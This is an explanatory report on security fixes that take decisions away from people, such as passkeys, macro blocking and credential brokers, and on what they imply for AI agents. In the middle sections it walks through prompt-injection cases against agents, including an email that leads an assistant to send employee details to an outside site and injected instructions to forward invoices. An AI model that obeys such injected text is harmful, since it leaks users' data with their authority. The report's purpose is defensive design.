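# Security fixes that removed human judgment, and what they imply for AI agents

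## What it means to take a security decision away from people

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender in a message to trick the recipient into handing over a password, opening a harmful file or paying money. Like many other attacks, it succeeds because someone makes a mistake, such as a user believing a false message or a programmer overlooking a flaw. Engineers have stopped some of these attacks by redesigning systems so that they no longer depend on people judging correctly. Those redesigns are relevant again because language models now read mail, browse the web and act on what they read, and attackers try to deceive them too.

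In December 2015 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs received a test phishing email that appeared to come from their IT department. The email claimed that their mailbox was full and that they could raise the limit by following a link and entering their email address, username and password. One letter in the sender's address was wrong, and the link led to a site outside the ministry. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports that 22% of the employees who had received no special preparation typed in a password.

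An employer can respond to a number like that by teaching staff to notice the wrong letter and the odd web address, or by changing the login so that a stolen password is useless to the thief, for instance by requiring a physical security key that works only with the real site. Teaching leaves the decision with the recipient and is meant to improve it. Changing the login is a structural fix, meaning a design change after which an attack fails whatever the targeted person, programmer or model believes or decides.

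### How much training achieves

Most large organisations train their staff to recognise phishing, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. The usual method is embedded training, in which the employer sends staff simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. The most thorough test of this method comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated campaigns sent to more than 19,500 of its employees over eight months in 2023.

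The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of just under 4,000. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups saw training pages that were either static text or interactive questions, and that either gave general advice or discussed the email the employee had just fallen for. The centre also randomised the order in which employees received the emails, so that a month of easy ones would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

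On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically significant (the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%), but it is small compared with the effect of the email's content, which the attacker chooses. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. Attackers also catch more people over time. About 10% of employees had clicked at least once after the first month, and 56% after the eighth. The mandatory yearly security course made no measurable difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it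 for over a year.

In the interactive groups, employees who had finished a training session were 19% less likely to click later than those who had not, but the training may not be the reason. Although the centre randomised who received the training, employees chose whether to finish it, and they finished fewer than a quarter of the interactive sessions. People who answer every question on a training page may well be more careful readers of email to begin with. Ho and colleagues counter that if careful people simply finish what they start, those who finished a static page should also have clicked less, and they did not. This weakens the selection explanation without ruling it out, because finishing a static page takes one click while finishing an interactive one takes real effort, so the two could select for different people. Most employees finished neither kind, and over half of all training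 sessions ended within ten seconds.

Training had a larger effect at the Dutch ministry than at San Diego. Before the mailbox email went out, Baillon and colleagues had divided 10,929 employees at random, office by office, into four groups. One group received three infographics about phishing, another received a simulated phishing email and a note revealing it the same day, a third received both, and the last received neither. In the unprepared group, 22% gave away a password, compared with 16% after the infographics, 14% after the simulated email and 13% after both. These are large effects from a randomised comparison, and they are the best evidence that training can work. Some of the difference from San Diego probably comes from the design, because everyone in the Dutch treatment groups received the treatment, whereas at San Diego only those who clicked saw a training page. The Dutch researchers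 also measured the result only once, forty days after the practice email and twelve days after the last infographic, using an email that closely resembled the practice one. Nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted eight months or extended to a different kind of lure.

Later studies disagree, partly because their methods differ. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, gave lecture-style or interactive training to about 12,000 employees of a US financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicks, while click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. Their untrained group had only 462 members, too few to detect a gain of 1.7 points reliably, so the result is evidence against a large benefit but not against a modest one. By contrast, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report that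 unsafe responses fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within a year across 20 companies with mandatory training. However, they had no untrained group for comparison, and the success rate of their phishing emails ranged from zero to 36%. They also emphasize that about 70% of the employees who fell for one email never fell for another, but chance alone would produce a similar figure. If every employee had clicked at random on 5.1% of ten emails, roughly the study's average, about 78% of those who clicked at all would have clicked exactly once.

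There is even some evidence that phishing training can do harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns at a large university and estimates that clicking on a simulated email and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that made an emotional appeal or clearly prompted people to report suspicious mail largely removed the effect. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) suggests an explanation that fits most of these findings. Employees rarely read the training content, and they fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge, so they benefit from the periodic reminder that phishing exists rather than from the content.

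Even in the most favourable result, from the Dutch group that received both treatments, 13% of 2,742 people gave away their passwords. That is about 350 passwords, and an intruder may need only one. Ho and colleagues therefore think that organisations would benefit more from technical measures, specifically hardware devices as a second step in logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

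### Removing the person from the task

The advice to try redesign before training is older than these trials. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the reasoning in 2008 in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which describes a four-step process. The designer first lists every security-critical task that the system relies on a person to do, then asks whether software or a well-chosen default could do each one instead. The designer then works out how people are likely to fail at the remaining tasks, and finally looks for ways to support them, such as clearer warnings, training or error-checking tools. If people still fail too often, the designer reconsiders automation, including imperfect automation that seemed unacceptable at first.

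Most of the framework describes how people fail, and the list is long enough to be a fair argument for automating where possible. A person has to notice a warning, attend to it for long enough, understand it, know what to do about it, remember this when the time comes, think it worth the trouble, and be able to do it. A failure at any of these steps can defeat the security measure. Cranor gives antivirus software as an example of progress. Early versions asked the user what to do about each virus, but by 2008 many programs repaired or quarantined the file by default, without asking.

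Cranor does not think that every task can be taken away from people. An email recipient may know that a colleague promised to send a file today, and a computer may not have that context. Some policies have too many special cases to write down as rules, and full automation can be too restrictive, slow or expensive. Her criterion is to remove the person where software is likely to make the better decision. This is not quite enough against an attacker, because software that outperforms people on ordinary mail may still do badly against someone who studies it and adjusts the attack.

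### A test for structural fixes

A stricter test has three parts. A design change counts as a structural fix against a given attack if:

1. a mechanism makes the decision;
2. the mechanism decides on a fact that the attacker cannot forge;
3. nobody can talk the target into overriding the decision.

Most filters do not qualify, because the decision must rest on a fact that an attacker cannot forge. A spam filter works without asking anyone, but it relies largely on a message's wording and appearance, which the attacker can change until the message gets through. An ordinary password manager comes close, but it does not meet the requirement that the user be unable to override the decision. It compares the current site's address with the one on record, which is a sound basis for a decision, and fills in nothing on a fake site. However, a user who is convinced that the page is genuine can still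 copy the password from the manager and paste it in by hand.

A hardware security key takes away the user's decision about whether a login page is genuine, at least where the site accepts no weaker way of logging in. The browser and the key tie each login to the site's real address, and the user has no secret to type into the wrong page or read out over the telephone. This protects only against stolen logins, and a convincing email can still fool the same user into paying a false invoice.

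The phishing warnings in 2008 browsers, which Cranor used as a case study, left the decision to the user. Firefox and Internet Explorer looked for signs of fraud and could show a warning in place of a suspicious page, with an option to continue anyway. The warnings did help, and most people in the user study that Cranor cites understood them and knew what to do. But some mistook the warning for a routine error page, and others trusted the phishing email so much that they kept clicking its link, hoping the problem was temporary. The option to continue reassured one participant, who "figured it couldn't be that bad."

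Cranor observes that browser makers believed they had to offer the option, though they could have blocked suspicious pages outright, which would make sense if false alarms were rare enough. Without the option, the warning would have met two parts of the test, but the browser would still have detected fraudulent pages by signs that an attacker can change, and it would have loaded any it missed. Such a measure may be well worth having because it lowers the number of victims, as training does, but a patient attacker can work around it.

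### The user's judgment and the programmer's

Some attacks exploit a decision made by a user. Phishing relies on someone reading a message and acting on it, and for years malicious macros, which are small programs inside office documents, relied on recipients clicking a button to let them run. Other attacks exploit a decision that a programmer made, or forgot to make, long before the attack. In one kind of memory error, a program accepts more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can give an attacker control of the machine. In database injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that changes the command.

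Nobody deceives the programmer in these cases. The programmer missed one check among thousands, perhaps years before the attack, and the user may do nothing wrong. To protect users, designers have to intervene when the user acts, and they often take away something people wanted, such as the freedom to run a macro from a colleague. Designers can guard against programmers' mistakes in a programming language, an operating system or a shared library, where users never see the fix, although older programs may need changes before they benefit. A programmer can also bypass the protection without any persuasion from an attacker, by skipping the safe method in a hurry and assembling a single database command by hand.

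### Language agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send mail or spend money by itself. A language agent is a language model connected to tools by ordinary software called the harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and any emails, documents or web pages the task calls for. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, for example to search a mailbox or send a message, and the harness carries it out or refuses it. Some tool calls only fetch information. Others are consequential actions, such as payments or deletions, which change something in the world with the user's authority.

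Much of the text the model reads is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the user or the system's operator may have written it. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this text so that the model follows them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. A user asks ChatGPT to go through the day's emails and research a process for new employees. One email looks like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but its action items include a passage meant for any assistant software that processes the mailbox. According to the passage, the assistant is fully authorised to take an employee's name and address from another message and submit them to a "compliance validation system", which the email links to. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

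The user in this example did not click anything and may never have opened the email. Attackers can also hide their instructions from people entirely, for instance in invisible text on a web page, which Fortune (2025) described in a report on AI browsers.

Before there were agents, an attacker who wanted those employee details would have needed a person to read the message, believe it and send the data. With an agent, the model reads the message, and its output determines whether the data leaves. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a benchmark of email agents, describes this as a change from adviser to decision-maker, since the model might once have only flagged suspicious mail for a person. The benchmark cites human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in simulated phishing, and reports failure rates above 97% for agents in configurations that the researchers had optimised to make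 them fail. Because of that optimisation, the figures are not a fair comparison of people and models, but the agents' rate indicates how heavily an agent's resistance can depend on its operator's standing instructions.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so a sensible employer has a separate system cap the refunds. The comparison holds well, but agents differ from people in ways that help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can rehearse a message against a publicly available model as often as they like, which they can't do with a particular finance clerk, and a message that works on one copy of the model has a good chance of working on the others. However, a developer can improve every copy by retraining the model once, which no hospital can do with 19,500 employees. OpenAI also expects that a maximally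 intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person.

Prompt injection also resembles database injection, because in both, text that should only be data is treated as a command. Programmers can prevent database injection by sending the command and the data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models, which do not inherently distinguish the two. The Record quotes the NCSC's view that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly fixed that way. OpenAI has written, in a post quoted by Fortune, that prompt injection, like scams on people, is unlikely to be fully "solved".

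If the model remains open to persuasion, the harness is the place to look for a structural fix, because it is ordinary code that stands between every tool call and its effect. Suppose the harness sends employee records only to addresses on a list that the employer maintains, and neither the model nor anything in an email can alter the list. The harness then decides whether to send the records based on their destination, and the model cannot change that decision. The restructuring email would have failed against this rule even if it had convinced the model. A legitimate request to send the same records to a new payroll provider would also have failed until someone at the company added the provider to the list.

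## Logins that work only at the real site, and credentials an agent cannot give away

Hardware security keys protect logins by comparing an address with one the attacker cannot change, much as a list of approved addresses protects employee records. One-time codes, a very common second step after a password, do not involve this comparison.

### How attackers phish a one-time code

Many sites ask for a short code after the password. The site sends it by text message, or an app on the user's phone generates it. The code expires quickly and works only once, so a thief who finds it in an old message cannot use it. However, the code does not depend on the page where the user types it.

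An attacker can relay a one-time code through a fake copy of the login page. When the victim types a password there, the attacker enters it at the real site, which sends the victim a genuine code. The victim expects a code because they are trying to log in, so they type it into the fake page, and the attacker forwards that too. Google's *New research* (2019) includes an example of such a page, which checks the victim's password in real time before asking for the text-message code. The attacker ends up with a logged-in session. NHIMG's *Phishing resistant web authentication and why MFA is not enough* points out that the attacker can keep using this session without the victim's phone.

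Prompts that ask the user to approve a login on their phone have much the same weakness. The prompt may show where the login comes from, so a careful user might notice something wrong, but the user still makes the decision.

### A WebAuthn login, step by step

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is the web standard behind security keys and passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issued the first version in March 2019 and the third in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. A passkey is a WebAuthn login credential that the user can keep on a hardware key, phone or laptop, or in a password manager. Below, "the device" means any of these.

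When a user registers with a site, the device generates a pair of keys for that site alone. The private key produces digital signatures, which the public key can check but not produce. The device keeps the private key and the site stores the public key with the user's account, so a thief who copies the site's database can't use it to log in. The device also records the site's domain name, which the standard calls the relying party ID and this report calls the site ID.

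W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the later logins in great detail. In outline:

1. The site's server generates a fresh random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the login page.
2. The page passes the challenge to the browser and requests a signature for a particular site ID.
3. The browser checks the request against the page's origin, meaning the scheme, host name and port of its address. The site ID must be the page's own domain or a parent of it, so a page at login.example.com may request a signature for example.com. If it is neither, the browser normally returns a security error and stops.
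4. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's origin. It sends the device a hash of this record (a fixed-length fingerprint of the data), together with the site ID.
5. The device looks for a key pair registered under that site ID. If it finds one, it waits for the user to press a button, enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint, and then signs.
6. The server checks that the record contains the challenge it has just issued and an origin it expects, that the device used the right site ID, that the user was present, and that the signature matches the stored public key.

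The signature covers two things at once:

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

Here C is the browser's record of the challenge and origin, A is the device's own data, including a hash of the site ID, and ‖ means joining two strings together. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output changes completely if a single character of the input changes. If an attacker edits the origin after the device has signed, the signature is therefore invalid.

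The user only has to press a button, enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint in step 5. The browser supplies the origin from the address it loaded, and neither the user nor the page can substitute a different one.

### The same login at a look-alike domain

Suppose a user has a passkey for example.com and follows a link to examp1e.com, where the digit 1 replaces the letter l. The attacker runs the same relay as before, passing a challenge from the real site to the fake page.

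If the fake page requests a signature for example.com, the attack fails at step 3. The browser finds that examp1e.com is a different domain and returns an error without passing the request to the device. If the page requests a signature for examp1e.com instead, the browser allows it, but the attack fails at step 5 because the device has no key pair under that name.

A more patient attacker might first persuade the user to create a passkey at examp1e.com. The device would then sign a record containing the wrong origin, using a key that is not registered with the real server, so the real server would reject the result at step 6. Replaying a genuine response from an earlier login would also fail, because that response contains an old challenge. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes these standards, lists protection against replay among the standards' main advantages.

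The comparison in step 3 is slightly less strict than it sounds. If an attacker takes over a neglected subdomain such as old.example.com, the browser will allow a request for example.com from there, and the real server has to catch the problem when it checks the origin. The standard also lets a company use one passkey across several related domains, and a browser that supports this feature checks with the real site before allowing the request. Both are matters for the site's engineers, and no message to the user can change them. Malicious software on the user's computer is a more serious exception, because the scheme assumes that the browser reports the origin accurately.

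A passkey therefore meets all three parts of the test for a structural fix against look-alike sites, as long as the real site accepts no other way into the account.

### What Google found

The best-known evidence that this works in practice comes from a statement Google gave to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018). In early 2017 Google began requiring all employees to use physical security keys instead of one-time codes from an app. By July 2018, the company said, nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts. At the 13% rate of the best-prepared group in the Dutch ministry's test, one phishing email sent to all of them would have yielded about 11,000 passwords.

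Google did not say how many accounts it had lost while employees still used codes, or how many phishing emails reached them afterwards. Its spokesperson reported "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which leaves out any that nobody noticed. The FIDO Alliance repeats the claim in a case study without adding a measurement of its own. Still, Google is an attractive target, and about eighteen months without a known takeover would be surprising if the keys had only made employees somewhat harder to fool. This suggests that the keys blocked the attack outright.

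The 2019 research, which Google carried out with New York University and the University of California, San Diego, allows a comparison between methods. When Google detected a suspicious login, for instance from a new location, it asked for additional proof of identity. Over a year the researchers measured how often each kind of proof stopped the attack:

| Additional proof | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
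|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Questions such as where the user last signed in also worked well against bots, but they stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks, because a phisher can put the same question on a fake page. No user who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

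Text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing, probably because most bulk phishers at the time did not bother to relay the codes to the real site, though doing so is simple. Targeted attackers got past the codes about a quarter of the time. They included criminals who charged about $750 to break into a single account and might keep trying for over a month. These rates therefore depend on how much effort attackers were making in 2019, and the codes would stop fewer attacks if relaying became easier. More effort at relaying would not help a look-alike site get past a security key.

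The 2019 study's result for security keys is weaker evidence than it looks. Google did not report how many users relied only on keys, and it estimated that targeted attacks threaten one user in a million. People who choose to buy a key may also be unusually careful. The employee figure does not have this self-selection problem, because Google required all employees to use a key.

### Adoption in 2026

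Passkeys provide the same protection without a separate piece of hardware. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion were in use. In its survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time (FIDO Alliance, *The State of Passkeys 2026*, 2026).

Records of actual logins show lower use. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that in the year to June 2026, passkeys accounted for 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay among users of the password manager Dashlane. People who pay for a password manager are probably keener on passkeys than most, but Dashlane analysed the passkey logins it handled itself, so it may have missed people who keep a passkey on their phone. A FIDO Alliance index launched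 in October 2025 shows similar use at nine large services, where 36% of accounts had a passkey but only 26% of sign-ins used one.

Workplaces are in a similar position. The FIDO Alliance surveyed 1,400 people involved in login decisions at organisations with at least 500 employees, and 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys for staff, or was deploying or testing them. Yet 57% said their employees still mainly logged in with a method that an attacker can phish, while 30% said passkeys were the main method. The report's summary applies the 57% only to organisations that have already deployed passkeys, but its chart appears to cover all 1,400 respondents, so the figure is poor evidence about incomplete rollouts. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security-key maker Yubico and the login provider Okta in which 43%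 of security professionals still used passwords to log in at work.

Governments are also promoting phishing-resistant logins. In September 2026, Britain began rolling out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). In the United States, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires phishing resistance at the highest of the federal standard's three assurance levels. Few companies have yet made passkeys compulsory for customers, though the owner of Yahoo Japan has set a deadline of spring 2027, according to Muncaster.

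### Phishing that still works

Most accounts with a passkey also accept weaker login methods. An attacker's page can tell the victim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and a code instead. According to NHIMG, such an account can be only as secure as its weakest login method. A user who always signs in with a passkey is more likely to find the request strange, but that again relies on the user noticing. To close the gap, the site has to stop accepting passwords and codes for that account.

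Sites hesitate to abolish every fallback because people lose their devices. In an experiment that Google described in 2019, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google challenged them, and 34% could not recall their secondary email address. A site without fallbacks still needs some way to let these people back in, and an attacker can try to use it by claiming to have lost a phone. In the FIDO Alliance's 2026 workforce survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore an employee's access after the loss of a passkey. Of those, 51% relied on an administrative recovery process, and 40% on a manager or colleague to vouch for the employee. An organisation can be confident of restoring an employee's access and still let an impostor in, and a colleague who vouches for a caller is making the kind of judgment that the passkey removed. Registering a second passkey in advance,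 which 41% mentioned, avoids that judgment unless the employee loses both.

Attackers can also steal the session cookie, which the server typically gives the browser after login to identify the user on later requests, so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A look-alike page cannot obtain this cookie from a passkey login, because the login never succeeds there. But malicious software on the user's computer can copy it, and an ordinary cookie works from any machine. Google has proposed tying the session to a key stored on the computer and having the browser regularly prove that it still has the key, so that a stolen cookie would soon stop working on other machines.

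Two other attacks take place at the genuine site, so the origin check does not stop them. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application with a provider such as Google or Microsoft and sends the victim a link to the provider's own permission page. The victim logs in with a passkey and clicks to let the application read their mail. The provider then issues the application an access token, a credential that lets software use the account, so the attacker never needs the password.

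Device-code phishing abuses a login method designed for televisions and other equipment without a convenient keyboard. The device displays a code, and its owner enters it on the provider's website using a phone or computer. An attacker starts this process on their own machine and sends the code to the victim, perhaps in a fake meeting invitation. When the victim enters it on the real website and logs in with their passkey, the provider sends the access token to the attacker's machine.

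Both attacks work because the victim authorises something they have misunderstood. Administrators can block these attacks without relying on the user's judgment by allowing only approved applications and switching off device codes for people who do not need them. Without these restrictions, the passkey confirms who the user is and which site they are logging in to, but not that they understand what they are agreeing to.

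### Keeping secrets away from the model

An agent also has to log in before it can do much with a user's accounts. The simplest way is to put the password in the text the model reads. Any web page or email it reads later might then contain a prompt injection asking for the password, and the only protection may be the model's ability to resist. Instructing the model to keep the password secret is like training an employee to do the same.

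A credential broker is ordinary software, either part of the harness or separate from it, that stores the user's credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf without showing them to the model. When the model requests a login, the broker gets the current page's origin from the browser and compares it with the origin stored alongside the password. If they match, the broker fills in the password and returns only a success message to the model. At a lookalike site such as examp1e.com, the origins don't match, so the broker fills in nothing. Injected text cannot make the model reveal the password, because the model never received it.

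Google uses part of this design in Chrome, whose built-in agent can browse and act on websites. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. The agent needs the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in to a site through Google Password Manager.

A person with a password manager can still paste the password into a fake page by hand. An agent with a broker is safer in this respect because the model doesn't have the password. This holds only if the developers have blocked the other ways the model could get the user's credentials. A model that reads the page's code or takes screenshots might see the password after the broker fills it in, so the harness has to hide that field. A model that can run programs on the user's computer might find the password file or the session cookies. A compromised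 agent could also tell the user that the login has failed and ask them to type the password into the chat.

Passkeys avoid some of these problems because there is no password on the page to read. But the W3C standard requires the server to check that a user was present, so an agent is not supposed to complete a passkey login alone. The natural arrangement is for the user to log in and the agent to continue within the session. The session cookie then needs the same protection from the model as a password.

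### Tokens for one service and one holder

Agents that connect directly to a mail or calendar service usually present an access token instead of logging in through a web page. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If an injected instruction causes the model to send such a token to an attacker, the attacker can use it until it expires or the provider cancels it. A broker can keep the token out of the model's text, but the token still travels to other services, and one of those may be malicious or poorly secured.

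An audience-bound token contains the name of the service that may accept it. Suppose an agent uses a calendar service and a travel service, and the travel service is malicious. The travel service can keep the token the agent sends it, but if it presents that token to the calendar service, the calendar service will find the wrong name in it and refuse it. A 2020 internet standard for resource indicators lets software specify which service it wants a token for. Since its June 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has required clients that use its authorisation scheme to specify the service. It also requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other service.

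Even if the calendar token names its service, a thief who steals it can use it there unless the provider also ties the token to a holder. Under a 2023 standard called DPoP, the agent's software creates a key pair, and the provider includes a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The software sends a fresh signature with every request, covering the request's web address and type. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot produce this signature, so the service refuses the request. The method resembles a WebAuthn login, except that software signs each request without anyone pressing a button.

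The private key has to be kept where the model can't read it, in the broker or in the computer's secure hardware. If the model can read both the token and the key, an attacker can ask it to reveal both.

### Signed payment mandates

A card number is also a bearer credential, and nothing in the number limits it to the purchase the user had in mind. If an agent types one into a shop's website, a dishonest employee or a thief could use it for other purchases.

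A payment mandate is a signed statement of what the user has agreed to pay for. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the shop first signs a description of the basket and its price. The user reviews it on a trusted screen and signs it with a key on their own device. The agent can carry the signed mandate from one party to another but cannot alter its terms, and the companies handling the payment can check the signatures against the transaction. If an injected instruction leads the agent to raise the amount from $80 to $800 or substitute another payee, the transaction no longer matches what the user signed, and those companies can refuse it.

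This works best when the user is there to approve the final basket. The protocol also allows purchases while the user is away, if the user has signed a more general instruction in advance, such as to buy running shoes for no more than $120. The limit holds whatever the agent reads. But the agent chooses the shoes and possibly the shop, so a dishonest seller could use false reviews to steer it towards a worthless pair for $119. A more precise instruction would reduce this risk but leave fewer decisions to the agent. A signature also doesn't help if a fraudster has already persuaded the user to make the payment.

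### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with the day's email, and one message contains an injected instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address. The broker has logged in at the real mail service, the token names that service, and the agent's software signs the request with the right key. If the model follows the instruction, the service receives a valid request and forwards the invoices. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none.

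The attacker in this example never obtains a credential, so protecting the credential does not help, but limiting what it permits can. A token that only allows the agent to read mail would stop the invoices from leaving through the mail service, and a token that expires after an hour would limit how long a compromised agent could continue. But a user who wants the agent to answer messages has to give it permission to send them, and the same token then permits both a reply the user would want and one the attacker has requested.

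Chrome therefore adds confirmations for what the agent does after logging in. Parker describes a deterministic check that requires the user's approval before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions on any site, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or hand the last step to the user. "Try" is appropriate because the software first has to recognise that an action is consequential, and Parker says Google is still working on how accurately it does this in edge cases. He gives no attack success rates, so the effectiveness of these confirmations is much less certain than that of withholding the password.

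## Macros blocked by a file's source, and agents that load instructions from files

An attacker who cannot get a password may still be able to run a program on the victim's computer. For many years, a common way to do this was to email a Word or Excel file containing a malicious macro, which is a program stored inside the file. Companies also use macros for legitimate work, such as filling in monthly reports, so Microsoft could not simply remove them.

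### One click to run a macro

Before 2022, Office opened a document from the internet with its macros switched off and showed a warning bar with an "Enable Content" button. If the user clicked the button, the macro ran, and Office treated that file as trusted from then on. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, attackers typically tried to convince recipients that the document was important and that viewing it required macros. The user had to decide whether the document was safe while seeing almost nothing that didn't come from the attacker.

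### How Office checks where a file came from

In 2022 Microsoft changed the default so that the decision depends on the file's source. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the process, which in outline is:

1. When a user downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web. The label contains a number for the file's source, such as 3 for the internet or 1 for the local network.
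2. When the user opens the file, Office looks for this mark.
3. If the file has the mark, Office checks for exceptions. It runs the macros if the file is in a folder designated as trusted, if a publisher that the computer trusts has signed them, or if the organisation's policy allows them. It also runs them if the user had already clicked "Enable Content" for that file before the change.
4. Otherwise, Office opens the document with its macros off. The new warning has a "Learn More" button and no "Enable Content" button.

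The mark is a simple form of provenance, a record of where data came from. An attacker who writes a document controls everything in it but cannot alter the mark, because the recipient's computer adds it after the document arrives.

Unless another policy or setting also blocks macros, users can still run a blocked macro by opening the file's properties and ticking "Unblock", which deletes the mark showing that the file came from the internet. An attacker can include directions for doing this in the email that carries the file, so blocking macros by default is not a full structural fix. Microsoft recommends that companies sign the macros they need and stop employees from adding trusted publishers themselves. Employees then have less reason to unblock files in their routine work, and a request to do so would look more unusual.

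After a brief reversal, the change reached the main release of Office for Windows on 27 July 2022 and the slowest business release in January 2023. It does not apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

### AutoRun and infected USB sticks

Eleven years earlier, Microsoft had restricted AutoRun, a riskier Windows convenience. When someone plugged in a USB stick, AutoRun could follow instructions in the stick's Autorun.inf file to start a program. Malicious programs used it to spread between computers without the attacker having to deceive anyone. A security notice that Microsoft (2009) revised in February 2011 describes updates for Windows XP and Vista that limited the feature to CDs and DVDs.

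Infections fell quickly. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011 the company's malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) adds that XP and Vista together had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three before.

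These are before-and-after comparisons, so other improvements may explain part of the drop, though it was large and came within months of the update. Windows 7 already had the restriction and would have made a useful comparison, but Microsoft's announcement gives no figure for it. Attackers could still persuade people to open a program on a USB stick, but each new infection would depend on someone making a mistake.

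### What replaced macros

Attackers began to abandon macros before Microsoft had finished blocking them. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that the use of macro attachments in the campaigns it analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disc image, holds other files, and a shortcut is a file that can start a program.

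Those figures end a month before the main release of Office began to block the most common kind of macro, so the block itself cannot explain much of the fall. Microsoft had announced the block in February 2022, and a similar change for an older type of Excel macro in October 2021, so attackers had time to prepare. Of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files, more than half had started after January 2022. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not victims, so nobody can tell from its figures whether fewer people were harmed.

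Containers were attractive to attackers because the software that opened them did not copy the mark to their contents. When someone downloaded an ISO file, Windows marked the ISO file but not the spreadsheet inside it. Office then treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old button to enable its macros. The attacker had not forged the mark or talked anyone into removing it. Attackers could also leave out the macro and put a shortcut or an ordinary program in the container.

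### ClickFix

By 2025 many attackers were using a method that needs no file. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake error message, browser update or CAPTCHA. It instructs the visitor to copy a command, paste it into the Windows Run box or a terminal, and press Enter. The command downloads the malware. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* points out that the attack gets past email filters and browser protections because users run the command themselves.

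The security company ESET measured a rise of more than 500% in ClickFix attacks in the first half of 2025, which made ClickFix the second most common method of attack after phishing, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. Microsoft's Defender Experts team ranked it higher, at 47% of the team's initial-access cases (those concerning how an intruder first got in) in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Each company counts only the attacks it sees, so neither figure is a share of all attacks.

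ClickFix remained common in 2026. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company ReliaQuest found it to be the leading way of delivering malware. It was not the leading cause of ransomware cases, however. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that 19% of cases in the third quarter began with malware, mostly delivered by ClickFix, while 28% began with an attack on a service exposed to the internet.

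ClickFix suggests that extra steps alone are a weak defence. A victim who will open a terminal and paste in a command would probably also tick the "Unblock" box if a message convinced them to. This doesn't prove that blocking macros caused the rise of ClickFix, which became prominent more than two years later.

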